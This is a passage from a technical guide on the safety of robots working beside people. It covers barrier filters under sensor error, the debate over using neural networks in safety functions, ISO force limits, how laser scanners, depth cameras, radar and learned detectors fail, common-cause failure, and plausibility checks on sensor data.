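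Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only for people who move as the model assumes. In their tests on the real arm, it was sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted gap was already below the minimum, because the person had moved faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum gap, which would help, but the guarantee would still depend on that assumption. The software also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, about seven times an hour, and repeated the previous command each time. One repeat moves the arm 2 mm at most, but an assessor would want proof that misses cannot happen many times in a row.

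### When the measured distance is wrong

The inequality applies to the true gap, but the filter has only a measured one. Cosner and colleagues state that the standard guarantee requires perfect knowledge of the robot's state. They simulated a two-wheeled balancing robot whose position estimate was wrong by 0.4 m. The robot left the safe region after three seconds, although the estimate placed it inside the region throughout.

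The same error in the example cell would be enough to make the robot hit the worker, even if the software had no fault and every command satisfied the inequality. Suppose the depth camera reports every gap as 0.4 m larger than it is. When the true gap is 0.50 m, the filter uses 0.90 m and permits full speed instead of 0.5 m/s. When the gripper touches the worker, the reported gap is still 0.40 m, so the filter still permits 0.3 m/s.

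If the builder knows the largest possible error, the filter can subtract it from the reported gap. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this version of the filter. With an error of up to *ε*, the speed limit in the cell becomes *α*(*d* − *ε* − *d*_min). For *ε* = 0.4 m, the arm stops at a reported gap of 0.65 m. This is safe if the camera overestimates the gap, but it prevents a handover if the camera is right.

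The harder problem is knowing *ε* for a neural network. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, point out that an out-of-distribution input can push the error far beyond a bound measured on familiar data. They use a margin that grows with the network's uncertainty, which they can estimate, for example, by training five networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. They find the largest ratio of actual error to estimated uncertainty on test data with known answers, then multiply each new uncertainty score by that ratio during operation to get the margin. If the largest ratio was 2 m per unit and an unfamiliar image scores 0.2, the margin is 0.4 m.

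This kept a small car and a four-legged robot safe in simulations. Yun and Azizan rightly call the result empirical assurance, because the ratio from familiar data is not guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar data. Five networks trained on the same images can also give the same wrong answer. If the camera does not detect the worker at all, there is no distance to subtract a margin from.

A barrier filter that uses the depth camera therefore works well for slowing the arm smoothly. It should not be the only thing protecting the worker unless the builder can qualify the camera and its network as safety equipment. In the cell, the scanner's stop protects anyone whose legs are in its field.

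### The argument over AI in safety functions

Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a worker reaches in 60 times an hour and a network has to detect the worker's hand each time. To meet that limit, the network must miss fewer than one reach in 60 million. A network that misses one in a thousand would fail about every 17 hours.

The number is demanding, but proving that a system meets it is harder still. Engineers can estimate how often electronic components fail at random, and they can add a second channel because both are unlikely to fail at once. But a network's misses depend on what is in front of the camera. If the network misses a hand in a grey glove against a grey bench, it will probably miss it every time, and so will a second camera running the same network. A measured error rate is valid only for conditions like those in the test,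 so even a change of gloves can invalidate it.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues for keeping AI out altogether, because nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation and such a system has no true fail-safe. It says the stop should follow defined logic that engineers can verify, and should work even when the navigation software misreads the scene. SupplyChainBrain identifies the author, Michael Bearman, as chief administrative officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers see this question. He compares AI safety systems with chatbots that invent facts, but the comparison is weak because a network trained only to detect people has a much narrower task. His point about fail-safes is stronger, since a scanner that loses power can switch its output to "stop", but a network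 that has overlooked someone produces the same output as one looking at an empty floor.

Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, asked in an interview quoted by Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots* how a robot will respond if its "AI brain" tells it to do something wrong. A verified layer is a good safeguard against mistakes by a policy that commands movements, but there may be no safeguard against mistakes by a network inside the safety function, because nothing behind that network catches them.

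Supporters of AI in safety functions reply that the conventional approach protects people by preventing useful work. Quartz (2026) reports that existing systems tend to slow or freeze a robot whenever someone comes near, which makes it practically impossible to pass tools or share a load. The chip maker NVIDIA, which sells computers for AI safety functions, argues that safety methods designed for structured environments no longer work once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Daniel Diez of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

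They argue on technical grounds that conventional sensors cannot detect in three dimensions or tell people from objects. The first claim is out of date. In June 2026 the Norwegian company Sonair announced a certified ultrasonic sensor with a 180-by-180-degree field of view. Sonair's *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026) describes it as independent of cameras and AI. Without any neural network, a sensor like this could detect the worker who leans in above the scanner's plane.

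The need to tell people from objects is a better argument. A humanoid that unloads shelves has to approach boxes but keep away from people, and a sensor that measures only distance would stop it in front of both. A designer can exclude fixed objects such as the bin from a protective field in advance, but not a trolley that someone parks in a different place every day.

A network that can only add stops cannot weaken the existing protection. If it misses someone, the scanner still works, and if it raises a false alarm, the cell loses production, provided that stopping is harmless. But a network that cancels a stop because it has classified an object as a trolley can remove the protection when someone needs it. A cautious builder can therefore use the first kind long before anyone can justify the second. However, if the risk assessment relies on the network's stop, for example because nothing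 else protects the leaning worker, that stop is a safety function even though the network can only add stops.

Certifiers are looking for ways to assess such networks, and the standards that would set requirements are still in development. In October 2026 the German testing company TÜV SÜD said that there were still few established procedures for using AI test results in a conformity assessment. With the software company QuantPi, it now offers statistical tests that estimate a model's error rate, with confidence limits, without access to the model's parameters. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score, but the confidence limits cover only the conditions the testers sampled, and TÜV SÜD says that the environments of humanoids and mobile robots are difficult to model and test in full.

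The argument for a learned safety function is weak for a single workstation with a fixed arm, because conventional devices cover the same hazards. It is much stronger for a humanoid that walks through aisles shared with people, but no one has yet proved that such a function keeps people safe there.

### What certified products actually certify

Several companies advertise certified safety and AI together, so a buyer could conclude that the AI is certified. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which moves at up to 10 m/s, was the first fast industrial arm without a fence to be certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. The company attributes this to "Physical AI" and says that all the arm's safety functions reach PL d. It describes the detection as range-based, meaning that the arm measures distances to objects. SGS Fimko, which issued the certificate, assessed only the arm, under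 ISO 10218-1, so the buyer still has to assess the tool, the workpiece and the cell.

Algorized (2026) goes further, announcing a "Predictive Safety Engine" on KUKA arms. The company says the engine is powered entirely by AI, distinguishes people from robots and objects, and predicts what a person intends to do. The only certified part it names is a Texas Instruments radar sensor, rated SIL 2. That rating applies to the sensor and is not evidence about the model that interprets its signal.

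Halos, NVIDIA's platform for robots, contains a safety island, a small processor with its own power supply and clock, isolated from the main computer. The island is "SIL 3 capable", which means that a builder may use it in a SIL 3 function if everything else in the function also qualifies. NVIDIA says that the operating system is certified to automotive safety standards and that its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications. These ratings help to ensure that the computer runs a program correctly and detects its own faults. If a neural network has learned to overlook grey gloves, it will still overlook them on a computer that works perfectly. NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory for robotic AI, but the head of the American standards body ANSI, in a statement published by NVIDIA, described the laboratory's work as a foundation for companies' "path to certification".

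Of the commercial humanoids, Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, comes closest to having a learned safety function. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes how AI and several sensors watch for people, while a separate safety controller makes the robot respond if someone comes too close. Digit already had a safety controller with functions rated PL d, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. But a rated controller can react only to people the perception system has detected, so the PL d rating does not cover the complete function, and Agility has not claimed that it does. Its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid (*Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*) that the NVIDIA computer is part of a safety case the company is still building. Agility expects the CE mark and plans early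 access for customers in the first half of 2027.

None of these announcements shows that a certifier has rated a neural network for detecting people near a robot. A buyer can check by asking the maker for the certificate and reading which function it covers, from sensing a person to stopping the robot, and under which conditions.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch someone, but the force and pressure must stay below set limits. Engineers achieve this with low speed, light arms, rounded surfaces, and joint sensors that stop the arm when it meets resistance. These sensors measure the robot rather than the person, so darkness, grey gloves and a neural network's mistakes don't affect them.

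Such protection matters because people do not always act as designers expect. Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Safety of REconfigurable COLLaborative robots for flexible manufacturing systems* (2020) describes an unfenced cell in which a large Fanuc arm and a worker loaded parts together. A laser scanner stopped the arm when anyone came within 0.5 m, except during tasks that required them to work closer. In four of the 30 recorded work cycles, the person entered at an unexpected moment, which led to a contact situation that the designers' task model had excluded.

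The limits depend on the body part and on whether the person can move away. In a brief impact, known as transient contact, the arm strikes a hand or shoulder that is free to recoil. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the arm traps the body part against something solid. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification whose requirements ISO has since moved into ISO 10218, gives these limits among others:

| Body part | Clamping | Brief impact |
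|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Forehead | 130 N | none given |
| Face | 65 N | none given |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg. The specification gives no impact value for the head, so designers have to keep a moving arm away from people's heads. The builder of a new cell should take the figures from the current ISO 10218-2.

The specification also has a simple model of an impact, which treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. The highest permitted speed is

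*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_body + 1/*m*_robot

where *F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The robot's effective mass, *m*_robot, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25 N/mm. If the moving parts of the cell's arm weigh 20 kg and it carries a 1 kg part, the highest permitted speed towards the chest is 0.60 m/s. With a 10 kg part it is 0.48 m/s. At its full 1.0 m/s the arm is too fast in both cases, so it has to slow down before the handover even if every sensor works.

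A free hand is light and recoils easily, so with the 1 kg part, the model gives a force of about 210 N at 1.0 m/s, which is within the limit for a brief impact. If the hand is lying on the bench, it cannot recoil, and the same calculation gives roughly 900 N. The designer can avoid this higher force by leaving enough space between the arm's path and the bench, or by lowering the speed wherever the arm could trap something.

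A sharp tool can injure someone even when the arm stays within its force limit, because the damage depends on pressure. For clamping, the specification allows 190 to 300 N/cm² on the hand, depending on the spot. A force of 140 N spread over 1 cm² produces 140 N/cm², which is below the limit everywhere on the hand. The same force on a metal edge 10 mm long and 1 mm wide produces 1,400 N/cm². To stay below 190 N/cm², the arm could press with no more than 19 N, which is too little for most work. A robot sold as safe for contact is no longer safe once it holds a knife or a freshly cut steel part, so the builder has to cover the edge or keep people away from it. A heavy part can also injure someone if it slips from the gripper, because limiting the arm's force doesn't slow the part's fall.

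Force limits also do little against a falling humanoid. If the centre of mass of the 129 kg Digit 5 drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 1,100 joules, while the cell's arm with its 1 kg part carries about 5.5 joules at full speed. Soft covers and weak motors cannot make up for a difference that large, so builders of humanoids have to rely much more on detecting people early and keeping the robot upright.

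## Listing the conditions in which sensors and perception models fail

A data sheet gives a sensor's accuracy under good conditions, but the builder also has to know what the sensor will report when the afternoon sun reaches the window or someone kneels behind a bin. A table is a practical way to record this, with each row listing a condition, its physical cause, the sensor's output, and whether the error is a missed person or a false detection.

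Failing to detect a person is a missed detection, and detecting someone who isn't there is a false alarm. A distance reading that is too long is partly a missed detection, because the person seems farther away than they are. One that is too short acts like a false alarm, because it causes needless stops. The effect of a missing reading depends on the software. If the software treats the gap as empty space, it misses anyone there, and if it treats the gap as an obstacle, it can raise a false alarm. The builder has to find out which the software does before filling in the last column.

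To find the rows, the builder can walk round the site during each shift and note dark, shiny and transparent surfaces, light sources, dust, other sensors, clothing, and the postures the work requires. The builder can base questions about each sensor on the guidance in Part 3 of IEC TS 62998, which covers the sensor's wavelength and measuring method, the material properties of whatever it has to detect, and interference from surrounding objects.

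### Laser scanners

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and times their reflections. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond and makes a round trip, so a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm.

Dark clothing returns a weak echo, but safety scanners are designed to detect it. According to *safeHDDM®*, a white paper from SICK (Hochleitner, 2019), they must detect material that returns only 1.8% of the light, such as black trousers, even on a leg in front of a reflector. This sensitivity causes false alarms, because dust in the air also returns weak echoes and a second scanner nearby sends pulses that look like the first one's own. Bright light can mask the echo from a person, in which case the scanner triggers a stop because someone could be there undetected.

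SICK's newer scanners send about 80,000 pulses per scan instead of about 500, at random intervals, and accept a distance only if many echoes match it. Hochleitner says they tolerate ambient light of up to 40,000 lux, four times the earlier figure. Direct summer sun can reach about 100,000 lux, so a builder should still keep it off the scanner. Hochleitner also advises against using these scanners without further measures in very dusty places such as sawmills.

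Reflectors are more dangerous than glare because they can distort the measured distance without triggering a stop. A retro-reflector, such as the strip on a safety vest, sends light back to its source, and the strong reflection can distort the measured distance to a leg beside it. SICK's *Operating Instructions microScan3* (2016) therefore require an extra 350 mm of distance if there is a retro-reflector within 6 m of the protective field. The instructions also prohibit mirrors in the field. A mirror deflects the beam, so the scanner measures the distance to whatever the beam hits next.

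Even without reflectors, a scanner's measurements are imprecise at the edges of objects, and manufacturers specify a margin to cover this. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study of scanners on transport vehicles, found that users often ignored these margins. Their protective fields looked correct on screen but left a strip along the boundary unprotected.

Even when a scanner measures every distance correctly, it can miss people because it only detects what crosses a flat plane. People can crawl under the plane, step over it or reach across it. SICK requires the plane to be at least 300 mm above the floor if the scanner's resolution is 70 mm, and a lower plane needs a finer resolution of 50 mm. To allow for someone reaching across, SICK adds between 0.85 and 1.2 m to the minimum distance, and adds the most when the plane is close to the floor. The worker who leans into the example cell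 is therefore at risk mainly if the cell is too small for that added distance. The scanner also has a blind area behind it, and its detection may be limited in the 50 mm in front of its cover.

### Depth cameras

A stereo camera photographs the scene through two lenses and looks for the same point in both images. It calculates the depth as

*Z* = *fB* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the lenses, and *d* is how far the point shifts from one image to the other. A small matching error, δ*d*, changes the depth by about *Z*²δ*d* / (*fB*). With lenses 5 cm apart and a focal length of 670 pixels, an error of a quarter of a pixel amounts to 7 mm at a distance of 1 m, 3 cm at 2 m and 12 cm at 4 m. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) shows this quadratic growth in measurements of real cameras.

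Matching works only if the surface has some visible detail. On a blank wall or plain overalls, many points look alike, so the camera finds no match or a false one. Active stereo cameras add detail by projecting an infrared pattern onto the scene, which also helps in the dark. But shiny surfaces distort the pattern. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, measured the effect on a mobile robot with a common active stereo camera, using at least 20 runs per setting.

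| | No glare | Mild glare | Severe glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing depth readings | 1.2% | 18.5% | 45.2% |
| Readings with large false distances | 0.5% | 9.4% | 27.6% |
| Emergency stops per 10 m | 0.12 | 2.35 | 6.84 |
| Successful runs | 100% | 81.5% | 28.6% |

The cause differed from place to place. On a polished floor, the pattern bounced off several surfaces before it reached the camera. At a glass wall, it passed straight through. On glossy tiles by a window, infrared from the sun swamped it, causing the worst result, 8.2 stops per 10 m. Tsai counted false obstacles and did not test whether the robot overlooked people, but a camera that loses almost half of its depth readings could miss a person too. A filter Tsai built to discard unreliable readings reduced the stops under severe glare to 0.85 per 10 m, but Tsai warns that it may also remove real obstacles near large mirrors or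 wet floors.

Time-of-flight cameras measure how long their own infrared light takes to return, so they do not need visible detail. They share many of the laser scanner's problems, but across a whole image instead of one plane. SICK makes a model for safety functions up to PL c. According to SICK's *Operating Instructions safeVisionary2* (2024), users should keep direct sunlight, halogen spotlights and infrared lamps out of its view, and it does not detect transparent objects. It could therefore miss a sheet of clear acrylic that someone is carrying. An ordinary depth camera may return no reading for such a sheet, or it may return the distance of whatever is behind it, as *When Depth Lies* (2026) notes. In the second case, the depth map can look plausible even though the distance is wrong.

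SICK requires at least 10 cm between its camera and the scanning plane of any laser scanner, because the scanner's light can disturb the camera. The lower edge of the camera's protective field should be no more than 200 mm above the floor, or the camera may miss someone lying down.

### Radar and ultrasound

Radar works in darkness and smoke, but a radar small enough for a robot has poor angular resolution, because a narrower antenna array produces a wider beam at a given wavelength. *What Limits mmWave Human-State Sensing for Robot Perception?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a beam width of about 14° for a typical compact array. At 3 m, the beam is roughly 0.7 m wide, so a person and a machine side by side can merge into one object. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a network can turn these coarse data into a complete, plausible skeleton, including joints that the radar could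 not locate. An engineer looking at the skeleton cannot tell which parts the radar measured.

*RadPose* (2026), a system that estimates body posture from radio reflections, failed most often when people sat or squatted, because the echoes from their joints merged. It also failed near wall corners and metal railings, whose strong reflections masked the person.

A radar ghost is a person the radar reports where nobody is standing. *RISE* (2025) traces ghosts to signals that take a detour, such as from the sensor to the person, then to a reflecting surface and back to the sensor. If those three distances are 2 m, 1 m and 2.6 m, the radar halves the total of 5.6 m and reports a second person 2.8 m away, in the direction of the reflecting surface. A detour is always longer than the direct route, so the ghost appears farther away than the real person. The ghost causes false stops but doesn't hide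 the real person. If something blocks the direct route, however, the ghost can be the only sign that someone is there.

People who stand still are harder for radar to detect, because many radars pick people out from the background by their movement. *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (2026) compares three ways of processing the signal from a low-cost radar. Accuracy for standing people ranged from 45% to 97%, depending on the person and the method. The test had only three subjects, but the spread is wide enough that a builder should ask a radar's supplier for test results with motionless people. In *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), the manufacturer's own processing detected a person lying on the floor in one frame and missed the same person in a later one.

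Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing an echo. Smooth surfaces at an angle reflect the sound away from the sensor, so it receives no echo, while thick soft clothing absorbs part of the sound. Repeated reflections between hard walls produce ghosts, as they do with radar, and escaping compressed air generates its own ultrasound. Sound also travels more slowly in cold air, so a sensor calibrated at 25 °C and used at 5 °C without correction would place a person 3 m away about 11 cm too far off.

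### Force sensing

Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure the total load on the arm, including its own weight and the part in the gripper. To find the force of a contact, the controller calculates the expected load and subtracts it from the measurement. An error in the expected load therefore looks like a contact or hides one.

If the payload is set to 1 kg but the gripper holds a 3 kg part, the extra 2 kg pulls the arm down with about 20 N. When the arm presses down on a worker's hand, the first 20 N of the hand's upward push only cancels that extra weight. The arm therefore stops at a contact force 20 N higher than it should, a serious error when the limit for clamping a hand is 140 N. If the gripper has dropped the part, the error is in the opposite direction, and the arm may stop without touching anything.

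Slow contact is also hard to detect because friction and temperature make joint readings drift, and some controllers compensate by ignoring slow changes. An arm that gradually squeezes someone against a bench produces the same kind of slow change. A builder can check for this problem by pressing the arm slowly against a force gauge, as well as testing with sudden impacts.

### Learned person detection

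A network can miss a person whom the camera has recorded clearly because of their posture, since most people in training images are standing. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a widely used set of training images, are upright. Training on images from the intended workplace may not solve this. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) found that people kneeling, squatting or bending deeply made up only about 2% of the examples in a library for construction robots, partly because the labelling software discarded examples in which it labelled the joints with low confidence. On four separate checks, examples of people in these postures passed only 26% to 66% as often as other examples.

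Agarwal and colleagues then measured the effect of posture in simulation. They rendered 200 construction scenes several times, keeping the places, cameras and light the same and changing only the people. The detector found 54.6% of 968 people when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures took up postures collected from real sites. Crouching people also look smaller, so the researchers repeated the comparison at equal heights for 130 clearly separated people. The gap in this group shrank from 29 points to 18 or 25, depending on which figures they resized, so size explains only part of it.

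The detector was weak because the researchers had fine-tuned it on just 200 images. However, a general detector without that training also lost about 15 points, so the direction of the effect is credible, though another detector might not lose the same amount. Recall also changed by 17 points when the researchers replaced one set of standing figures with another, which may be just as important. A test in which everyone wears the same overalls could therefore be badly misleading.

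Ono tested an extreme case by laying clothes on the ground to represent casualties. The best standard detector scored 0.97 on ordinary scenes but only 0.54 on the clothes, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false detections. Empty clothes have no head or hands, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for real people lying down.

The largest of these studies concerns partly hidden people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on photographs of 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. They compared how often the detectors missed people when a given joint was visible and when it was not.

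| Hidden joints | Average increase in missed people |
|---|---|
| Ankles, knees, hips | 21.1 points |
| Wrists, elbows, shoulders | 12.2 points |
| Eyes, ears, nose | 4.7 points |

The detectors missed 22% of people on average, and roughly twice that share of people whose legs were hidden. The images were street photographs rather than an experiment, so part of the difference may arise because people with hidden legs were in more crowded scenes. The result still matters for factories, where benches and bins often hide people's legs. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people walking. People with bent elbows, who are often holding a phone or pushing a cart, were easier to detect than people with straight arms, so carrying something does not seem to make detection harder unless the object hides the person, as a large box would.

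The choice of detector and its settings affected miss rates at least as much as any of these factors. At the same confidence threshold, the best detector missed 6% of people and the worst missed 42%. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold for a small general-purpose detector from 0 to 0.75, its miss rate rose from 6% to 62%, so a miss rate means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

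Models that predict what a worker will do need a view of even more of the body. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in a human-robot assembly task, a model recognised the worker's intention with 77% accuracy with the face covered, but only 43% with the upper body covered.

Special clothing can make people easier to detect, as long as they wear it and it stays visible. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that recognised safety vests by their reflective strips. This worked well up to 4 m unless something covered the strips, but some people in an orchard may not wear a vest. The same project's camera classifier did well on test images but worse in the field. In a cell like the example, reflective strips can also disturb the scanner and the depth camera because they are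 retro-reflectors.

Poor light usually brings motion blur, because a camera needs a longer exposure in the dark. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 2 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure and 6 cm during a 30-millisecond exposure, and at 6 cm the fingers blur into a streak. Dirt on the lens, strong compression and lost data can remove the same detail even in good light, so the table should include them too.

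### Common-cause failure

A builder who knows that one sensor can fail will often add another. Suppose each of two cameras misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same person once in a million. But if low sun blinds both cameras at once, they do not count as two independent witnesses. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and describe it with a factor *β*, the share of failures that affect both channels. The chance that both miss is then approximately

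*P*(both) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the result is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the figure for independent failures, even though only a tenth of the misses have a shared cause. Reducing each camera's random errors hardly helps, because the first term accounts for almost all of the result.

Sensors can share a weakness even if they work on different principles. *MAROON* (2024) compares a passive stereo camera, an active stereo camera, a time-of-flight camera and a radar on the same 45 objects. At close range, all three cameras had average depth errors between 31 and 40 cm on a mirror, while the radar's error was less than 1 cm. A majority vote among the four could have rejected the only correct measurement. The radar had its own weaknesses, including an error of about 7 cm on a candle, which radio waves partly pass through. It also took about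 78 seconds to process each depth image, which is too slow for use on a robot.

A second sensor therefore adds most when it fails under different conditions from the first. Ono's own camera, for example, identifies clothing by how the fabric reflects four bands of light and ignores its shape. It scored 0.94 on the clothes on the ground, where the standard detectors failed, but only 0.34 on ordinary scenes, where they did well. It cannot replace those detectors, but it tends to fail in different situations. The camera and the detectors all need light, so they can all fail in the dark.

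Sensors and their networks can share more than light and training images. A forklift can knock a bracket that holds both sensors, and a fault in a shared power supply or clock can affect both. A technician who misunderstands the required margins will probably set every field too small.

How each sensor fails also matters. Sunlight can affect both the laser scanner and the depth camera in the example cell, because both use infrared. The scanner triggers a stop when sunlight blinds it, so the worker stays safe even while the camera's data are useless. The danger comes from conditions in which neither sensor detects the person and neither triggers a stop. A builder can find these conditions by putting all the sensors in one table, with a row for each condition showing how every sensor responds.

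### The table for the example cell

These rows apply if the builder has added a network to detect people in the depth camera's images. The leaning worker is the most serious entry, because the scanner cannot detect them and the bench that hides their legs also makes the network more likely to fail.

| Condition | Physical cause | What the sensors report | Person hidden or invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
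| Low sun through the window | Infrared in sunlight drowns the sensors' own light | Camera: gaps and false distances. Scanner: a stop, if dazzled | Camera: either. Scanner: invented |
| Polished steel part in the gripper | The surface reflects the camera's light in other directions | Camera: gaps or false distances around the part. Scanner: no effect, because the part is above its plane | Camera: either; a hand beside the part may vanish in a gap |
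| Reflective strips on the worker's trousers | The strips send light straight back to its source | Camera: false distances. Scanner: a distance error, which the extra 350 mm has to cover | Partly hidden if a distance is too long |
| Worker leans in over the bench from outside the scanner's field | The beam passes below the body, and the bench hides the legs from the camera | Scanner: an empty field. Camera: a head, trunk and arms, which the network may not recognise | Hidden from the scanner, possibly from both |
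| Worker kneels to pick up a dropped part | The posture is rare in training images | Scanner: the legs, if they are in its field. Camera: a clear image in which the network may find nobody | Hidden from the network |
| Part 2 kg heavier than the payload setting | The controller subtracts too little weight | Joint sensors: about 20 N too little force when the arm presses down | Contact partly hidden |

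## Checking sensor readings for plausibility

A plausibility check compares a reading with something the system already has, such as the time, the sensor's range, recent readings, a second sensor or the robot's joint angles. The cheapest checks run first because they need only the message itself. In the example cell, a depth image would go through these checks before the policy or the speed filter used it:

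1. Is the message recent and complete?
2. Could the sensor have measured this value?
3. Could the scene have changed this much since the last reading?
4. Does a second sensor agree?
5. Does the image fit the arm's own position and movement?

An accurate image of an unfamiliar scene passes all five, so these checks catch only readings that conflict with something.

### Freshness and completeness

A sensor's driver usually attaches a timestamp and a sequence number to each message. The receiver uses the timestamp to calculate the message's age and gaps in the sequence numbers to detect lost messages. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted mobile robot with an arm, warns that the time an image reaches the computer's buffer is not necessarily the time the camera took it. The image may therefore be older than its timestamp suggests. An engineer can measure this delay by filming a light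 that flashes at a known time.

*Zephyron* also relates the age limit to the clearance and the robot's measured stopping behaviour. Suppose the cell's arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a worker standing still 0.50 m away. If the arm needs 0.20 m to brake and the builder keeps 0.10 m in reserve, 0.20 m remains, which the arm covers in 0.20 s. If a command takes 0.05 s to reach the motors, the image may be at most 0.15 s old.

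Common software allows much longer gaps in sensor data. Nav2 is an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, and its collision monitor stops the robot when obstacles enter a zone around it. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* states that the monitor is not safety-certified and that, by default, it stops the robot when a sensor has sent nothing for 2 seconds. The example configuration raises this limit to 5 seconds, except for the laser scanner, where it is 0.2 seconds. With these settings, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s could travel 5 m after its depth camera's last message before the monitor stops it.

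Until October 2023, the monitor let the robot keep driving when a sensor stopped sending data. The developer doisyg (2023) proposed an optional stop, and the project's maintainers decided to make it the default. Users can still turn it off by setting the time limit to zero.

A message can also be fresh but missing many readings, like the depth images in Tsai's glare tests, which lacked almost half of theirs. The collision monitor stops the robot when at least four points appear in a stop zone. Under that rule, a fresh message with no points looks the same as a clear floor, so the builder needs a separate check that counts the valid readings in the area where people could be.

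### Missing data and empty space

The second check tests whether the sensor could have produced the value. A scanner with a range of 0.1 to 10 m cannot measure 14 m. The difficulty is deciding what the software should record when it has no measurement. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* sets a convention of three special values for this in ROS, a widely used set of robot software.

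| Value | Meaning | Safe assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Something is too close to measure | Occupied |
| NaN ("not a number") | The measurement is invalid or missing | Unknown |
| Plus infinity | There is probably nothing within range | Free, but only for objects the sensor can detect |

Before this convention, drivers often recorded an invalid reading as the maximum range plus one, which a program could mistake for a long, clear view. Some developers still do something similar. In a forum thread, fergs (2021) explained to a user that NaN stands for an erroneous, invalid or missing measurement. The user had replaced every NaN with the maximum range and reported that it worked, but the program would then have treated anyone whose clothing returned no echo as empty space.

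NaN can also get past a badly written check, because a computer treats every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN as false. A program that rejects values below the minimum or above the maximum therefore accepts NaN. If the program then slows the arm only when the distance is less than 0.5 m, that comparison is also false, and the arm continues at full speed. Open Robotics recommends accepting a value only if it lies between the two limits.

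A robot's program must not treat a lack of valid sensor data as evidence that nobody is there. A laser beam that returns from a wall 4 m away has normally crossed 4 m of free space, but a beam that doesn't return could have hit black cloth, a mirror or nothing. A safe program therefore distinguishes free, occupied and unknown space, and treats unknown space as occupied wherever a person could be. The collision monitor does this by default when it reads a map of the surroundings, although users can turn that off as well.

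### The statistical gate

For the third check, a program can use a simple speed limit. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm in a tenth of a second, so a jump of 40 cm between two readings that far apart is suspicious. Tracking software refines this by predicting the next position and allowing for the uncertainty of both the prediction and the sensor. For a single distance, it calculates

*d*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)² / *S*, with *S* = *σ*_p² + *σ*_m²

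where *z* is the measurement, *ẑ* is the prediction, and *σ*_p and *σ*_m are the standard deviations of the prediction and the measurement. The program rejects the reading if *d*² exceeds a threshold. With normally distributed errors, a threshold of 6.63 accepts 99% of correct readings. For a position in three dimensions, the program uses a matrix of uncertainties in place of *S*, and the equivalent threshold is 11.34.

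Suppose a program tracks the distance between the robot's base and the worker's hand ten times a second. The hand has been resting 1.00 m away, so the program predicts 1.00 m again. With uncertainties of 2.0 cm for the prediction and 1.5 cm for the camera, *S* is 6.25 cm², so the combined standard deviation is 2.5 cm.

| Measurement | Cause | *d*² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 m | Ordinary noise | 0.64 | Accepted |
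| 0.60 m | Reflection from a steel part | 256 | Correctly rejected |
| 0.90 m | The worker grabs for a falling part | 16 | Wrongly rejected |
| 0.70 m | The same movement, 0.1 s later | 144 | Wrongly rejected |

In the last two rows, the hand accelerates from rest to 2 m/s in the first tenth of a second, covering 10 cm, and travels another 20 cm in the next tenth. If the program keeps its old prediction and uncertainty, the score rises as the hand gets closer to the robot. The tracker still places the hand at 1.00 m when it is really at 0.70 m.

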